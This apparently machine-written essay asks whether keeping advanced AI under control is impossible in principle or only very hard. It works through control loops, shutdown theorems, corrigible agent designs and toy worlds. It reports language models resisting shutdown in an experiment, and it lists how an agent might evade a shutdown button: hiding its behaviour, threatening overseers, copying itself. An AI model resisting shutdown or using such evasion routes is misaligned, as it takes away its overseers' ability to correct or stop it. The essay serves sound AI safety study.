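# Is Controlling Advanced AI Impossible or Only Intractable? Limits on Monitoring and Intervention, and Whether They Bind Every Possible Mind

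## The dispute, and what "control" and "impossible" mean

The AI control problem is how to keep advanced artificial intelligence safe for people, when it first appears and for as long as it exists. It mainly concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work, and any more capable systems that follow. Most research on the problem assumes that a solution exists but is hard to find. A small group of writers argues instead that no person, institution or machine, however intelligent, could keep such AI safe in the long run, and that looking for a method is like looking for a perpetual motion machine. Critics reply that these arguments show only that the problem is very hard, perhaps too hard for anyone to solve in time.

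Remmelt Ellen's online essay "The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?" argued that machinery able to maintain itself without people would eventually make the Earth unfit for them, whatever goals its builders had given it. In 2023, after a long argument with Ellen in the comments, Mitchell Porter summarised the position as two claims. The first is that evolutionary feedback necessarily overwhelms every self-maintaining control system, because the parts whose effects happen to favour their own survival and spread will survive and spread, whether or not the system as a whole acts to prevent it. The second is that no self-modifying learning system can guarantee anything about its future decisions. Ellen accepted the summary.

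Porter saw no argument for impossibility in either claim. Both involve an intelligent system trying to model and manage something. Success seemed contingent to Porter, since some minds in some worlds would succeed and others would fail. Porter was sure that one could describe toy worlds (small imaginary worlds with a complete list of rules) in which both claims are false. This leaves the question of what about the actual world would defeat all possible minds, even one with a perfect theory of control and excellent means of monitoring its surroundings and intervening in them.

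Ellen answered that there are fundamental limits to how many of its own effects a system can control, and that the share it can control shrinks as its parts grow in number and complexity. Selection acts on all of the effects, including those the system can't control, so no amount of intelligence inside the system can bring everything selection acts on under its control.

Ellen's answer is a claim about all minds in this world, so no toy world in which a mind succeeds can refute it, though a single one would refute a claim about all minds in all worlds. But her answer still needs some fact about the actual world that would make every mind in it fail, which is what Porter was asking for.

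Porter expects superintelligence soon and thinks that people may fail to make it safe in time, so this is not a dispute between an optimist and a pessimist. Porter objected that Ellen had given arguments for practical unsolvability but presented them as arguments for unsolvability in principle. Ellen replied that practical unsolvability would also be reason enough to restrict AI development. That may well be right for policy, but it still matters which of the two is true, because more time, money or intelligence (including that of AI systems) can overcome a practical obstacle but not an impossibility in principle.

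### The parties

The longest academic case for uncontrollability comes from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) noted that nobody had published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem is solvable in principle. He concluded that it is not solvable, and that people can hope for safer AI but never for completely safe AI. But he also wrote in the same paper that nobody yet knows the status of the problem "with any degree of confidence". A year earlier, in *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) had listed more than forty impossibility results in a table. They marked the uncontrollability of AI as proven only "under degenerate conditions" and indicated that the proof was not rigorous. In a later book, quoted by Courthouse News when it was published,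 Yampolskiy wrote that a proof of solvability or of non-solvability "would be the most important proof ever", which suggests he did not think he had one.

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher of design, developed the evolutionary argument. Ellen, who regards Landry as a mentor, put it into plainer language and called it substrate-needs convergence. Will Petillo then summarised it in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, which Ellen helped edit for accuracy. Petillo declined to say there whether the argument is true, but reported becoming less sceptical as he grew more familiar with it.

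These writers share a research programme called Limits to Control. Its public description, also titled *Limits to Control*, lists three aims: to find fundamental limits to the control of fully autonomous AI, to find processes in such AI that exceed those limits, and to derive impossibility theorems from the conflict between these processes and long-term safety. In *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, an earlier version of the description, Ellen wrote of processes that are "impossible to control". The current version uses the weaker phrase "cannot be sufficiently controlled", which raises the question of how much control would be enough.

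Members of the group held a workshop at the University of Louisville from 11 to 13 June 2025. In their announcement, the organisers treated continued human control over increasingly autonomous systems as a hypothesis to investigate. The planned sessions included Landry on virtual machines in recursive feedback, Thibaud Veron on engineered toy models of control, and the researcher Anders Sandberg on theoretical limits to control, in a talk subtitled "Do any of them actually tell us anything?"

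Among the critics, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which studies threats to humanity's survival, addressed the question before Porter and approached it differently. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) answers Alfonseca and colleagues, who had used a theorem about computer programs to argue that nobody can guarantee the safety of a superintelligence. The reply predates Ellen's essay and does not discuss evolution, but one of its points applies to the whole dispute. Even if something cannot be known about arbitrary programs, it may still be possible to know it about a particular, carefully designed program.

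### The control loop

A thermostat illustrates the technical sense of "control". The *state* of a system is its condition at a given moment. If only warmth matters, the state of a room is its temperature. The *state space* is the set of states the system could be in, here every temperature the room could reach. Whoever sets the thermostat chooses part of that space, say 19 to 21 degrees. *Distilling the Internal Model Principle part II*, which explains a theorem from control engineering, calls this set of good states K and the whole space X. The aim is for the system to be in K after a large number of steps. The *controller* is whatever steers the system. A *disturbance* is anything else that changes the state, such as cold weather, an open window or a room full of guests.

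The thermostat works in a loop. It senses the temperature by reading its thermometer. It has a very crude model, in which that single reading stands for the warmth of the whole room. It compares the reading with the target and acts by switching the heater on or off. Then it senses again, and the new reading reflects both the heater's effect and any disturbances since the last one.

Suppose a thermostat takes a reading every ten minutes and turns the heater on only if the reading is below 20 degrees. Over each ten minutes, the heater adds 2 degrees if it is on, and the room loses 1 degree to the cold outside. Starting from 18 degrees, the room warms to 19 and then 20, cools to 19 with the heater off, and keeps alternating between 19 and 20. If someone then opens a window and the loss rises to 3 degrees, the heater stays on but the room still gets 1 degree colder every ten minutes. The thermostat's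 readings and rule are still correct, but the heater is too weak to make up for the loss.

Control can also fail because of poor monitoring. If the thermometer is in the sun, it may show 24 degrees while the rest of the room is at 15, so the heater stays off even though it is powerful enough to warm the room. If the thermostat takes a reading only every six hours, the heater, which warms the room by 6 degrees an hour with the window shut, adds 36 degrees before it is switched off. Porter was referring to these two parts of the control loop when he spoke of a mind's ability to monitor and to intervene, and a mind needs both to control anything, however intelligent it is.

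For AI, Ellen divides the loop into five steps. The controller detects inputs, models the environment, simulates how effects will spread through it, compares those effects with reference values that matter for human safety, and corrects them by acting on the environment. A thermostat lacks the simulation step, but it can wait until the room is too cold and then correct the temperature. Some errors can't be corrected afterwards. Brcic and Yampolskiy define a catastrophic outcome as a state from which there is no way back to the desired part of the state space. To avoid such states, a controller must act before the error shows up in its readings, so it needs a forecast, and the quality of that forecast limits the quality of its control.

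An AI that keeps its own parts and side effects within bounds is a controller, so a controller need not be human or separate from what it controls. Ellen therefore thinks that alignment, the attempt to give an AI goals that are good for people, does not escape the problem. One commenter on the essay proposed giving an AI a well-specified goal and letting it pursue that goal freely, without human control. Ellen replied that the AI would still have to check its effects against the goal and correct them, and so would run its own control loop. On that reading, any limit on control in general also limits alignment, and Porter's phrase "all possible minds" includes the AI itself.

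### What counts as control

Both sides can use the definition in Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey, which says that system A controls system B if A "can influence system B to achieve A's desired subset of state space". A system here is any part of the universe, so the definition covers a thermostat and a room, a government and a company, or an AI and its own hardware. A needs only the power to bring about the result it wants, by any method, and that result need not be good. Brcic and Yampolskiy remark that people with full control often make unsafe choices.

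*Limits to Control* repeats this definition and adds a stricter one, under which engineering control of fully autonomous AI requires a system that tracks effects internally (detects, models and simulates them, and gauges how far they are out of line) and then corrects them externally. Though placed among the definitions, this is a claim about what controlling such AI requires, and one can doubt it. For example, a farmer who builds a fence to keep sheep in a field controls where the flock is by the survey's definition, but not by the stricter one, because the fence doesn't detect, model or correct anything. If some AI could be safe in the same way, because its design leaves no path to the dangerous states, then a proof that tracking and correcting must fail would not apply to it. Ellen would answer that no such barrier would hold against machinery that keeps rebuilding itself, but that is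 a further premise that needs its own argument.

Whether a system counts as controlled also depends on which effects the controller has to track. If it must track all of them, the thermostat fails as well, since it does not track humidity, draughts or the motion of nearly every molecule in the room. Ellen does not require this. Ellen concedes that every method of control is incomplete, and asks whether the extent of control that is possible exceeds the extent that is necessary. This seems to me the right question, but it makes the case for impossibility harder to make.

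A definition of control can also decide in advance whether control is possible. Sawsan Haider, in a paper on containing AGI, defines complete control as full predictability of an AI's actions together with total adherence to safety requirements, and finds it unattainable. But control does not in general require prediction. Someone who writes a chess program stronger than herself cannot predict its moves, because if she could, she would play as well as it does. She can still be certain that every move will be legal.

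The survey's definition does not address luck. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Someone who wins the lottery without cheating has reached the desired state but did not control the outcome, because they could not win reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise either, because it would happen without any action. Chin and colleagues also argue that people need to control their food supply, their institutions and the other things they care about, and that they might be able to do so without commanding every AI.

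Chin and colleagues let whoever sets the goal decide how reliable control must be, and give the example of equipment that has to work 95 percent of the time. Yampolskiy wants 100 percent where the survival of humanity is at stake. How long control must last matters as much as the percentage. *Limits to Control* defines the long term as for ever in theory and hundreds of years in practice (over a thousand in Ellen's earlier version). If a safeguard has a one in a million chance of failing fatally in any given year, the probability that it lasts n years is (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ, which is about 99.95 percent for 500 years and tends to zero as n grows without limit. So the safeguard looks excellent by the practical definition but is certain to fail by the theoretical one. It would probably last for ever if the yearly risk fell fast enough. For example, if the risk halved every year, the total could never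 exceed two in a million.

*Limits to Control* defines safety as requiring only that the conditions AI brings about stay within the range in which humans can survive. This makes the impossibility claim bolder, because it would mean that no controller could secure even that much.

### Five senses of "impossible"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, distinguished two uses of the word "impossible". It can mean that something has been mathematically proven impossible from specified axioms, or it can mean "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy quotes this distinction and sets out to establish impossibility in the first sense. He also quotes Yudkowsky's warning that calling friendly AI impossible in theory is a claim about every possible mind design, which a single counterexample would refute. Yudkowsky thought it more likely that the problem is solvable but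 that nobody will get around to solving it in time.

Even a proof from axioms shows only that control is conditionally impossible, meaning that no controller can succeed if the axioms hold. Porter challenged the categorical claim that no controller of any kind can succeed, whatever its intelligence or resources. Getting from the conditional claim to the categorical one requires showing that the axioms are true of the actual world and of every mind in it. The literature on AI control uses "impossible" for proofs, failures of imagination, and several cases in between.

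Some things are impossible because their descriptions are **contradictory**. A square circle is one example, and no intelligence or change in the laws of nature could produce it. Similarly, an AI assistant cannot carry out every order from two owners if one tells it to stop the car and the other tells it to drive on. Yampolskiy gives conflicting orders as one reason for not wanting an AI that simply does as it is told. This kind of impossibility is absolute, but it applies only to an exact set of demands, and we can often drop one demand and keep most of what we wanted.

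A question is **undecidable** if no single procedure gives the right yes-or-no answer in every case, even with unlimited time. The standard example is whether a program will eventually finish or run for ever, which no checker can answer correctly for all programs. CSER agrees that there is also no checker that can take the code of any AI and determine whether it will ever do something unsafe. But individual cases may be easy. CSER observes that a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is predictable. Similarly, people have proved Pythagoras' theorem even though there is no general method for proving mathematical statements.

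A problem is **intractable** when a procedure for solving it exists but the resources it needs grow beyond anything realistic. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ passwords of twenty lower-case letters. A machine that tried a trillion every second would need about 630 million years to try them all, and each further letter multiplies the time by 26. Brcic and Yampolskiy put intractability in a separate category from the limits of deduction. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives an AI example, stating that checking an AI's safety in certain bounded environments is PSPACE-hard in the worst case. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows as a polynomial in the size of the input, and the known methods for such problems can take exponentially long. Because this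 result is about the worst case, the particular AI that somebody wants to check may be much easier. Porter used "intractable" more loosely, for any problem that a mind cannot solve, which blurs the line that Porter wanted to draw.

**Excluded by physics.** A wheel that drives a mill forever without fuel can be described without contradiction, but it would violate the conservation of energy. In AI, a computer on Earth cannot steer a robot on Mars around a hole that opens one second before the robot reaches it, because a radio signal takes about three minutes to arrive even when the planets are at their closest. Moving the controller into the robot would help, but a better program on Earth would not. Physical limits hold for every mind, but what they forbid often depends on where the mind is and what it has to work with.

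A task can be impossible in the sense that it is **beyond anyone's present ability**. For most of history nobody could send a person to the Moon, but by the middle of the twentieth century, as Chin and colleagues note, the goal had become plausible. Nobody today can read the billions of numbers inside a large language model and fully explain why it answers as it does. That may change, or people may run out of time before it does. People easily mistake this kind of impossibility for a stronger one. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, found this mistake in Landgrebe and Smith's argument that AGI is impossible because nobody can perfectly model the human neurocognitive system. Rapaport objected that they had shown only that it is practically impossible with current mathematical techniques.

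Petillo separates strong arguments for impossibility from weak ones by whether the contradiction they point to is genuine or only apparent. One can usually resolve an apparent contradiction by changing the level of abstraction, either by thinking about the problem more broadly to find new kinds of solution or by breaking it into parts and looking more closely. For example, a flying machine heavier than air seems to contradict the fact that heavy things fall, but looking at its parts shows that a wing can push air downwards. A contradiction is genuine when the principles behind it are comprehensive enough to rule out any such solution. Conservation of energy, for instance, rules out a perpetual motion machine no matter what magnets, weights or extra wheels an inventor adds.

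Yampolskiy has compared permanent control of AGI to a perpetual motion machine. *Why They Disagree*, a 2025 analysis of opinions about AI risk, lays out his argument premise by premise from an interview. He reasons that guaranteeing permanent safety amounts to writing the most complex software ever without bugs and keeping it that way for a hundred years or more, which nobody has done with any complex software. That record is good evidence that the task is beyond anyone's present ability, but not that a law like the conservation of energy forbids it. Another premise, that a self-modifying system can always store parts of its code in its environment, where guarantees about its internal code no longer apply, comes closer to such a law. If that were true of every such system, better programming would not help. But it may depend on what the system's builders allow it to write to.

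## Which minds the claim covers

Porter asked what would defeat "all possible minds", meaning mostly the minds that would do the controlling. Yudkowsky warned that calling friendly AI impossible is a claim about every possible mind design, but was referring to the minds that people would have to make safe. These claims are different, so evidence for one often doesn't support the other.

### Two universal claims

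Take some world and some period of time as given. Let K(c, m) mean that controller c can keep mind m safe, in the sense that what m brings about stays within the range people can survive. Let a be the AI that somebody proposes to build, and let h be humanity with all its institutions. Then one can claim either of the following:

- The no-controller claim: for every controller c, not K(c, a). Nothing can keep this AI safe.
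- The universal-escape claim: for every capable mind m, not K(h, m). Humanity can't keep any capable mind safe.

Neither the no-controller claim nor the universal-escape claim implies the other. Suppose there are only two controllers, humanity and a machine overseer, and two capable minds, a and b. If neither controller can keep a safe, but humanity can keep b safe, then the no-controller claim is true and the universal-escape claim is false. If humanity can't keep either mind safe, but the machine overseer can keep both safe, then the universal-escape claim is true and the no-controller claim is false.

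A stronger statement, that no controller can keep any capable mind safe (for every c and every m, not K(c, m)), implies both weaker statements. It is false if even one controller can keep one capable mind safe.

The no-controller claim is that there is a mind no controller can control. The universal-escape claim is that humanity cannot control any of the minds considered. An AI can also be its own controller, and Ellen's claim that an AI cannot contain its own effects concerns this case.

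### Minds that do not escape

The universal-escape claim is easy to refute unless "capable" is defined narrowly. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent, due to Martin and colleagues, that knows its environment and always acts optimally. It gets a negative reward in every state except the one in which it is switched off, where it gets zero. If the reward is −1 per step, running for ten steps totals −10 and being off totals 0, so the agent switches itself off as soon as it can. A better planner would only switch itself off sooner. The agent is fairly safe and almost useless. Its uselessness is a reason to restrict the claim to useful minds, but the claim would then no longer cover all minds.

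A mind that wants to obey can be useful. Under Brcic and Yampolskiy's definition, its owners control it even if it could refuse, because they can bring about the result they want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described an agent of roughly this kind, which takes a request to shut down as evidence that shutting down would serve its goal. Suppose a robot thinks a plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average. If the robot asks first, and the owner can tell whether the plan is good, the owner stops it when it is bad, so asking is worth 6. If the owner judges wrongly with probability e, asking is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than going ahead when e is below 0.4. The robot then has a reason not to disable its off switch, but it loses that reason if it becomes certain about the plan. The example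 therefore shows that a deferential mind is possible, but not that every mind with a benevolent goal would defer.

Human beings are the third case. They have general intelligence, and many of them keep promises and look after others even when they could gain by not doing so. They therefore show that a general intelligence can be aligned, at least roughly and unreliably. Porter asked Ellen why people can toilet-train an infant but could not persuade a superintelligent machine civilisation to stay off the Earth. Porter later cited the cows of India, which the Hindu majority has never agreed to eat, as an example of a more intelligent species showing lasting restraint towards a less intelligent one.

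Ellen replied that an infant depends on its parents, that evolution has shaped it to heed them, that its body stops growing, and that its mistakes do only local damage. None of this would be true of machinery that maintains itself. The reply has some merit, because no person has ever been more capable than everyone else combined, so human decency is weak evidence about minds that are. But Ellen's reasons all concern one kind of system and its circumstances, so the human example still counts against the claim that general intelligence as such cannot be controlled.

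### The orthogonality thesis

Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, published in 2012, gives a more general reason to doubt that every mind resists. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) describes it as the claim that any level of intelligence is in principle compatible with any final goal (a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake). People usually cite the thesis as a warning that a very intelligent AI need not care about human beings. But if the thesis is right, there is also a possible mind at every level of intelligence whose final goal is to do what the people responsible for it ask and to let them switch it off.

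The orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, has exceptions. For example, a mind whose only goal is to become stupid will not stay intelligent for long. To defend the claim that every sufficiently intelligent mind would escape control, one would have to show that obedience is another exception, and that enough intelligence always destroys it.

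Instrumental convergence, from the same 2012 paper by Bostrom, comes closest to such an argument. Some subgoals, such as staying in operation, help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so agents with very different goals may all resist shutdown. This does not show that every possible agent would resist it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that staying in operation can help with one of them but conflict with the set as a whole.

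*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that has the same limit. In one of their environments, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down permanently. The rooms leave it with more options than shutdown does, so for most reward functions, an agent that maximises its average reward will avoid shutdown. Suppose there are ten states in which an agent could remain for ever, including shutdown, and the reward for each is drawn at random from the same distribution. Shutdown is then best for one reward function in ten. The other nine give the agent a reason to resist shutdown, which is worrying for anyone who picks goals blindly, but the tenth is a counterexample to the claim that every agent would resist.

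Actual systems also vary, and the same system can behave differently under different instructions. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, all from 2025) resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2 percent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4.

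The orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goal can exist. It doesn't provide a way to produce an obedient mind, and an obedient mind could still do harm that it failed to foresee. So the thesis counts against the universal-escape claim but has little effect on the no-controller claim.

### What the shutdown theorems cover

The shutdown problem is to design a powerful agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved three theorems about why this is hard. They are the most exact results available on which minds resist shutdown, because they list the conditions an agent must meet for the theorems to apply.

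In the setting of the First Theorem, an agent can leave the button alone, in which case it expects a press with a probability of, say, 0.5. It can also try to prevent the press, which lowers the probability to 0.1, or try to cause it, which raises the probability to 0.9. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent and, for each, asks whether an agent could violate it and still be useful.

| Premise | What it requires | If the agent lacks it |
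|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is on offer | A correcting term in its goals could make it indifferent to the button, but known versions fail in other ways |
| Backward Induction | It predicts what it would do after each action, and uses this to choose now | It can't think even one step ahead |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It doesn't mind tampering as such, and cares only about what else happens | It may leave the button alone, if its aversion is general and strong enough |
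| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | If it is indifferent between A and B, it doesn't mind probability moving from one to the other | No clear help with shutdown |
| Transitivity | If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C | No clear help with shutdown |
| Better Chances | It prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of A and a lower chance of B | It can't act sensibly under uncertainty |

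An agent that satisfies all six and prefers what happens if the button is not pressed will reliably try to prevent the press, because doing so raises its chance of the better outcome from 0.5 to 0.9. If it prefers what happens after a press, it will try to get the button pressed.

This matters because the Second Theorem makes it unlikely that useful agents are usually indifferent, if their preferences are *complete*. An agent with complete preferences either prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent between them. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can discover zero to five in either a short life or a long one. For a given length of life, it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with four, adding one fact to either life would make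 the agent prefer that life. The agent can therefore be indifferent about at most 6 of the 36 pairs, and must have a preference in at least 30.

The Third Theorem concerns what an agent will give up to control whether it is shut down. It keeps Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness, and adds that the agent judges a life only by how well it achieves its goals at each step and when shutdown comes. It also assumes some patience, meaning the agent will sometimes accept less now for more later. Such an agent will sometimes give up progress on its goals to prevent or cause shutdown. For example, a fact-finder patient enough to prefer 101 facts tomorrow to 50 today will give up the 50 to still be running tomorrow. Less patient agents would give up less, but they would also be less useful.

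Thorstad accepts the mathematics of the First Theorem but disputes how widely it applies. In Thornley's setting, nobody has yet asked the agent to shut down. If somebody does, the agent learns that continuing may be dangerous. An agent that cares about human wishes has a reason to distinguish histories in which it complied from those in which it fought the request, so it violates the theorem's premise about button manipulation. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

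Thornley had considered training an agent to be averse to tampering, but doubted that anyone could be confident in the result. The agent could hide its behaviour, mislead or threaten its overseers, build a decoy button, or make copies of itself that ignore the real button. The aversion might not extend to all of these, or might give way when the stakes are high. Both Thorstad and Thornley can be right, because Thorstad's obedient agent is plainly a possible mind and Thornley's doubt is about whether people could produce one and know that they had.

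### The escape through incomplete preferences

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes dropping Completeness instead. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet prefer mint with chips to plain mint. People often have such preferences, but no assignment of numbers to the three flavours can represent them, since pistachio would need the same number as each of the mints, and the mints need different numbers. Thornley uses "preference" to mean only a pattern of choice. An agent prefers one option to another if it always picks it, and lacks a preference if it picks between them at random.

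The proposal is to train agents that have preferences only between lives of the same length. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring the probability of each length of life.

Suppose an agent cares only about making paperclips. If it leaves its shutdown button alone, it is equally likely to have a short life, in which it makes 4, or a long one, in which it makes 10. Tampering with the button reduces its output by one paperclip in either case but raises the probability of a long life to 0.9. An ordinary maximiser compares the expected outputs, 7 and 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 3 = 8.4, and tampers. Thornley's agent adds the outputs for the two lives without weighting them by probability. It compares 4 + 10 = 14 with 3 + 9 = 12 and leaves the button alone, so people can still switch it off even though its goal is useless and possibly dangerous.

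A sequence of trades can lead some agents with incomplete preferences to pay for something they could have had for free, which might give a clever agent a reason to repair its preferences. Thornley answers that an agent can avoid such losses by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers think this is irrational, but an engineer only needs it to be possible.

Some early evidence suggests that machines can learn the pattern. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Cullen, Garland and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, each with a button that delays shutdown. The training lowered an agent's reward when it kept choosing to run for the same length of time. In grids not used in training, agents trained with two standard algorithms scored about 0.75 out of 1 both for choosing randomly between lengths and for collecting coins within the length they chose. A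 language model, which only had to pick from five described courses of action, scored 0.96 and 1.0 respectively. These tasks are much simpler than running a company or a laboratory.

The method also has a drawback. Thorstad points out that an agent that is neutral about length will press the delay button only about half the time, even if pressing it would yield a thousand times as many coins. A working off switch may justify that loss, but it helps only if someone sees the danger and presses it in time.

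### Provably corrigible agents

*Corrigible* is a wider term than *shutdownable*. In Nayebi's version, a corrigible agent shuts down when asked, neither prevents shutdown nor seeks it, passes these traits on to any agents it creates, and otherwise gets on with its task. Nayebi first proves that no agent that maximises a single stream of reward can be corrigible across all environments that contain an off action, a way for the agent to replace its own reward with a larger one, and some disasters that its reward function mistakenly scores as positive.

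Nayebi's solution is to give the agent five separate scores, for deferring to people, preserving the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The scores are weighted so that no gain on the lower-weighted ones can make up for a failure to defer. Suppose the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and task scores range from −1 to 1. Acting without approval moves the first score from +1 to −1, which lowers the weighted total by 14. The scores for telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task can add at most 8 + 3 + 2 = 13, so in a single round the optimal policy is always to wait for approval. The proof holds at any level of intelligence, which makes it a counterexample to the idea that every capable agent must resist.

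Real agents act over many rounds and have to learn their scores from data. Nayebi's Theorem 3 bounds the chance of a violation for such agents, but only under very demanding assumptions. The number of rounds must be fixed, and the error in the learned scores must stay below a limit in every possible history, including kinds that never came up in training. The promised net benefit also requires a human who always switches the agent off when continuing looks worse than stopping.

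The condition on patience is stricter still. Let γ be the weight the agent gives the next round relative to the present one. The theorem requires each safety margin to exceed 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where S is roughly the sum of the five weights. The first three weights are larger than the fourth, so S is more than four times the fourth weight, while one of the margins is smaller than the fourth weight. So γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1/8, and γ below 1/9. This means the agent cares less than a ninth as much about the next round as about this one, and Thornley found that this sort of impatience limits usefulness. The bound on failure also grows more than ninefold with each added round. Over ten rounds, it is informative only if the error is more than 400 million times smaller than the smallest margin.

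The multi-round theorem is thus far from a guarantee for a useful agent, although a better proof might relax its conditions. Nayebi also considers agents whose values an attacker has overwritten and shows that no general procedure can determine which of them will ever misbehave.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) adds a safety layer to a utility-maximising agent. The proof covers arbitrarily advanced agents, but only in "non-hostile universes", because a hostile universe may contain forces strong enough to break the layer.

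### Human overseers and other overseers

Anthony Aguirre's essay "Control Inversion" (2025) is a test of the no-controller claim, because it argues at length that superintelligence would be uncontrollable. Aguirre lists five requirements for meaningful human control: people must be able to understand the system, change its goals, set bounds on its behaviour, override its decisions, and shut it down in an emergency. Some of these go beyond control as the survey defines it. An owner might keep a system safe without understanding it, as with the chess program that makes only legal moves.

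Aguirre then gives three arguments. One is that control is adversarial, so people would be in conflict with something faster, more strategic and more capable than themselves. This argument would also apply to an AI overseer weaker than the system it oversaw, but not to one that was equally capable. It is much less persuasive if the system has no wish to resist.

Another argument is meant to hold even if alignment is perfect. Aguirre imagines a human chief executive who lives at a fiftieth of the company's speed, so an eight-hour night for the executive is 400 hours for the company, or ten working weeks. In the newsletter Import AI's account, the staff mean well but route decisions around the executive, who is hardly ever available. An AI executive that ran at the company's speed would not have this problem. Delay limits any overseer that is slower than what it oversees, but the factor of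 fifty comes from human brains. Putting a fast AI between the people and the company does not remove the speed gap, because the people must control that AI if they are to keep the final say. The argument therefore casts doubt on every arrangement with a human at the top, but it leaves open whether the fast AI could keep things safe by itself.

The last argument is about competition between companies and states, economic pressure to delegate, and the chance that AI systems spread on their own. These are facts about how people are developing AI now, and a different society could change many of them. Aguirre allows that a technical route to controlled superintelligence might exist, through formally verified systems that developers extend slowly and very carefully, but thinks it would need a near-complete reversal of current priorities. Aguirre's subject is human control throughout. In the *Executive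 summary* of *Keep the Future Human*, an earlier essay, Aguirre asked "how can we control something that we can neither understand nor predict?", where "we" means humanity. If the arguments succeed, humanity's row in the table has failures in the columns for superintelligent minds, but other rows are hardly affected.

An AI that builds a successor is in one of those other rows. It can lose control of the successor even if it thinks as fast and knows the successor's design in detail. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) models agents that can take resources from anyone weaker. The creator of a new AI loses everything under certain conditions, including that the new AI is stronger than whoever switches it on and wants more than the weaker agents hold. These conditions don't require the creator to be human. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the consequence that an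 AI might face its own control problem when it switches on a stronger one. A cautious AI therefore has a reason not to switch on a stronger successor, or to copy its safeguards into the successor, as Nayebi's agents must.

An AI's own side effects are a different case because they have no goals. In the discussion of *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?*, Ellen suggested asking whether any reasoning spread across an AI's connected parts could steer the physical feedback from those parts away from undesirable outcomes. Neither willingness to obey nor a working off switch would settle that question, since a perfectly obedient AI might still release a pollutant that neither it nor its owners had noticed. The theorems of Thornley and Nayebi therefore do not answer Ellen's argument, and Aguirre's argument about slow human overseers gives it little support.

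### Existing, building and recognising

The examples above make it very likely that some capable minds are safe, at least in the sense that they would accept correction. Whether people can build one and whether they could recognise it are separate questions.

Something can exist and be easy to recognise but practically impossible to find. A twenty-letter password is easy to check by typing it in, but guessing it at random is hopeless. The same might be true of safe minds if they were rare and developers could only sample at random. Training is much better than random sampling, but nobody knows whether it is good enough.

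Training has the opposite problem, in that people may build a safe mind without knowing it. In Thornley's example, trainers penalise an agent for blocking the shutdown button until it stops doing so. The agent may have become averse to tampering in general, or it may avoid only the tricks it was penalised for. It would behave the same way in training in either case, and nobody can currently tell which is true by examining its internals.

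Developers need to recognise only the system they mean to use. A design like Nayebi's would help, because people could read the five scores and their weights directly. But developers would still have to know that, for example, the part that detects deception works in untested situations. Two agents could have the same design and the same weights on the scores, and differ only in whether that part is accurate.

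## Toy worlds: where control succeeds and where it fails

A toy world in which a controller succeeds refutes the claim that control fails in every world, but not Ellen's claim that it fails in ours. It does show that any explanation of why control would fail in our world has to cite a relevant difference between our world and the toy one.

Someone who claims that no controller can succeed in our world therefore has to name a feature F of our world and defend two statements: that no controller succeeds in any world with F, and that our world has F. Toy worlds can test the first statement. If a controller succeeds in a toy world with F, then F isn't enough to rule out control, and the claimant has to add something to it. For example, a machine made of unreliable parts doesn't have to become unreliable in the end. The mathematicians John von Neumann and Peter Gács each described a world in which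 every part is unreliable but control can still succeed.

### A tank with three safe levels

One toy world is a water tank whose level x is a whole number. Levels 1, 2 and 3 are safe. At each step the controller reads the level and adds u, which can be −1, 0 or 1. Then the weather adds w, also −1, 0 or 1, which nobody can predict.

The rule u = 2 − x keeps the tank safe forever. The controller adds one unit at level 1, removes one at level 3, and does nothing at level 2. The level is then always 2 when the weather acts, so it ends the step at 1, 2 or 3, and the same reasoning applies to the next step. A float and a valve could carry out this rule.

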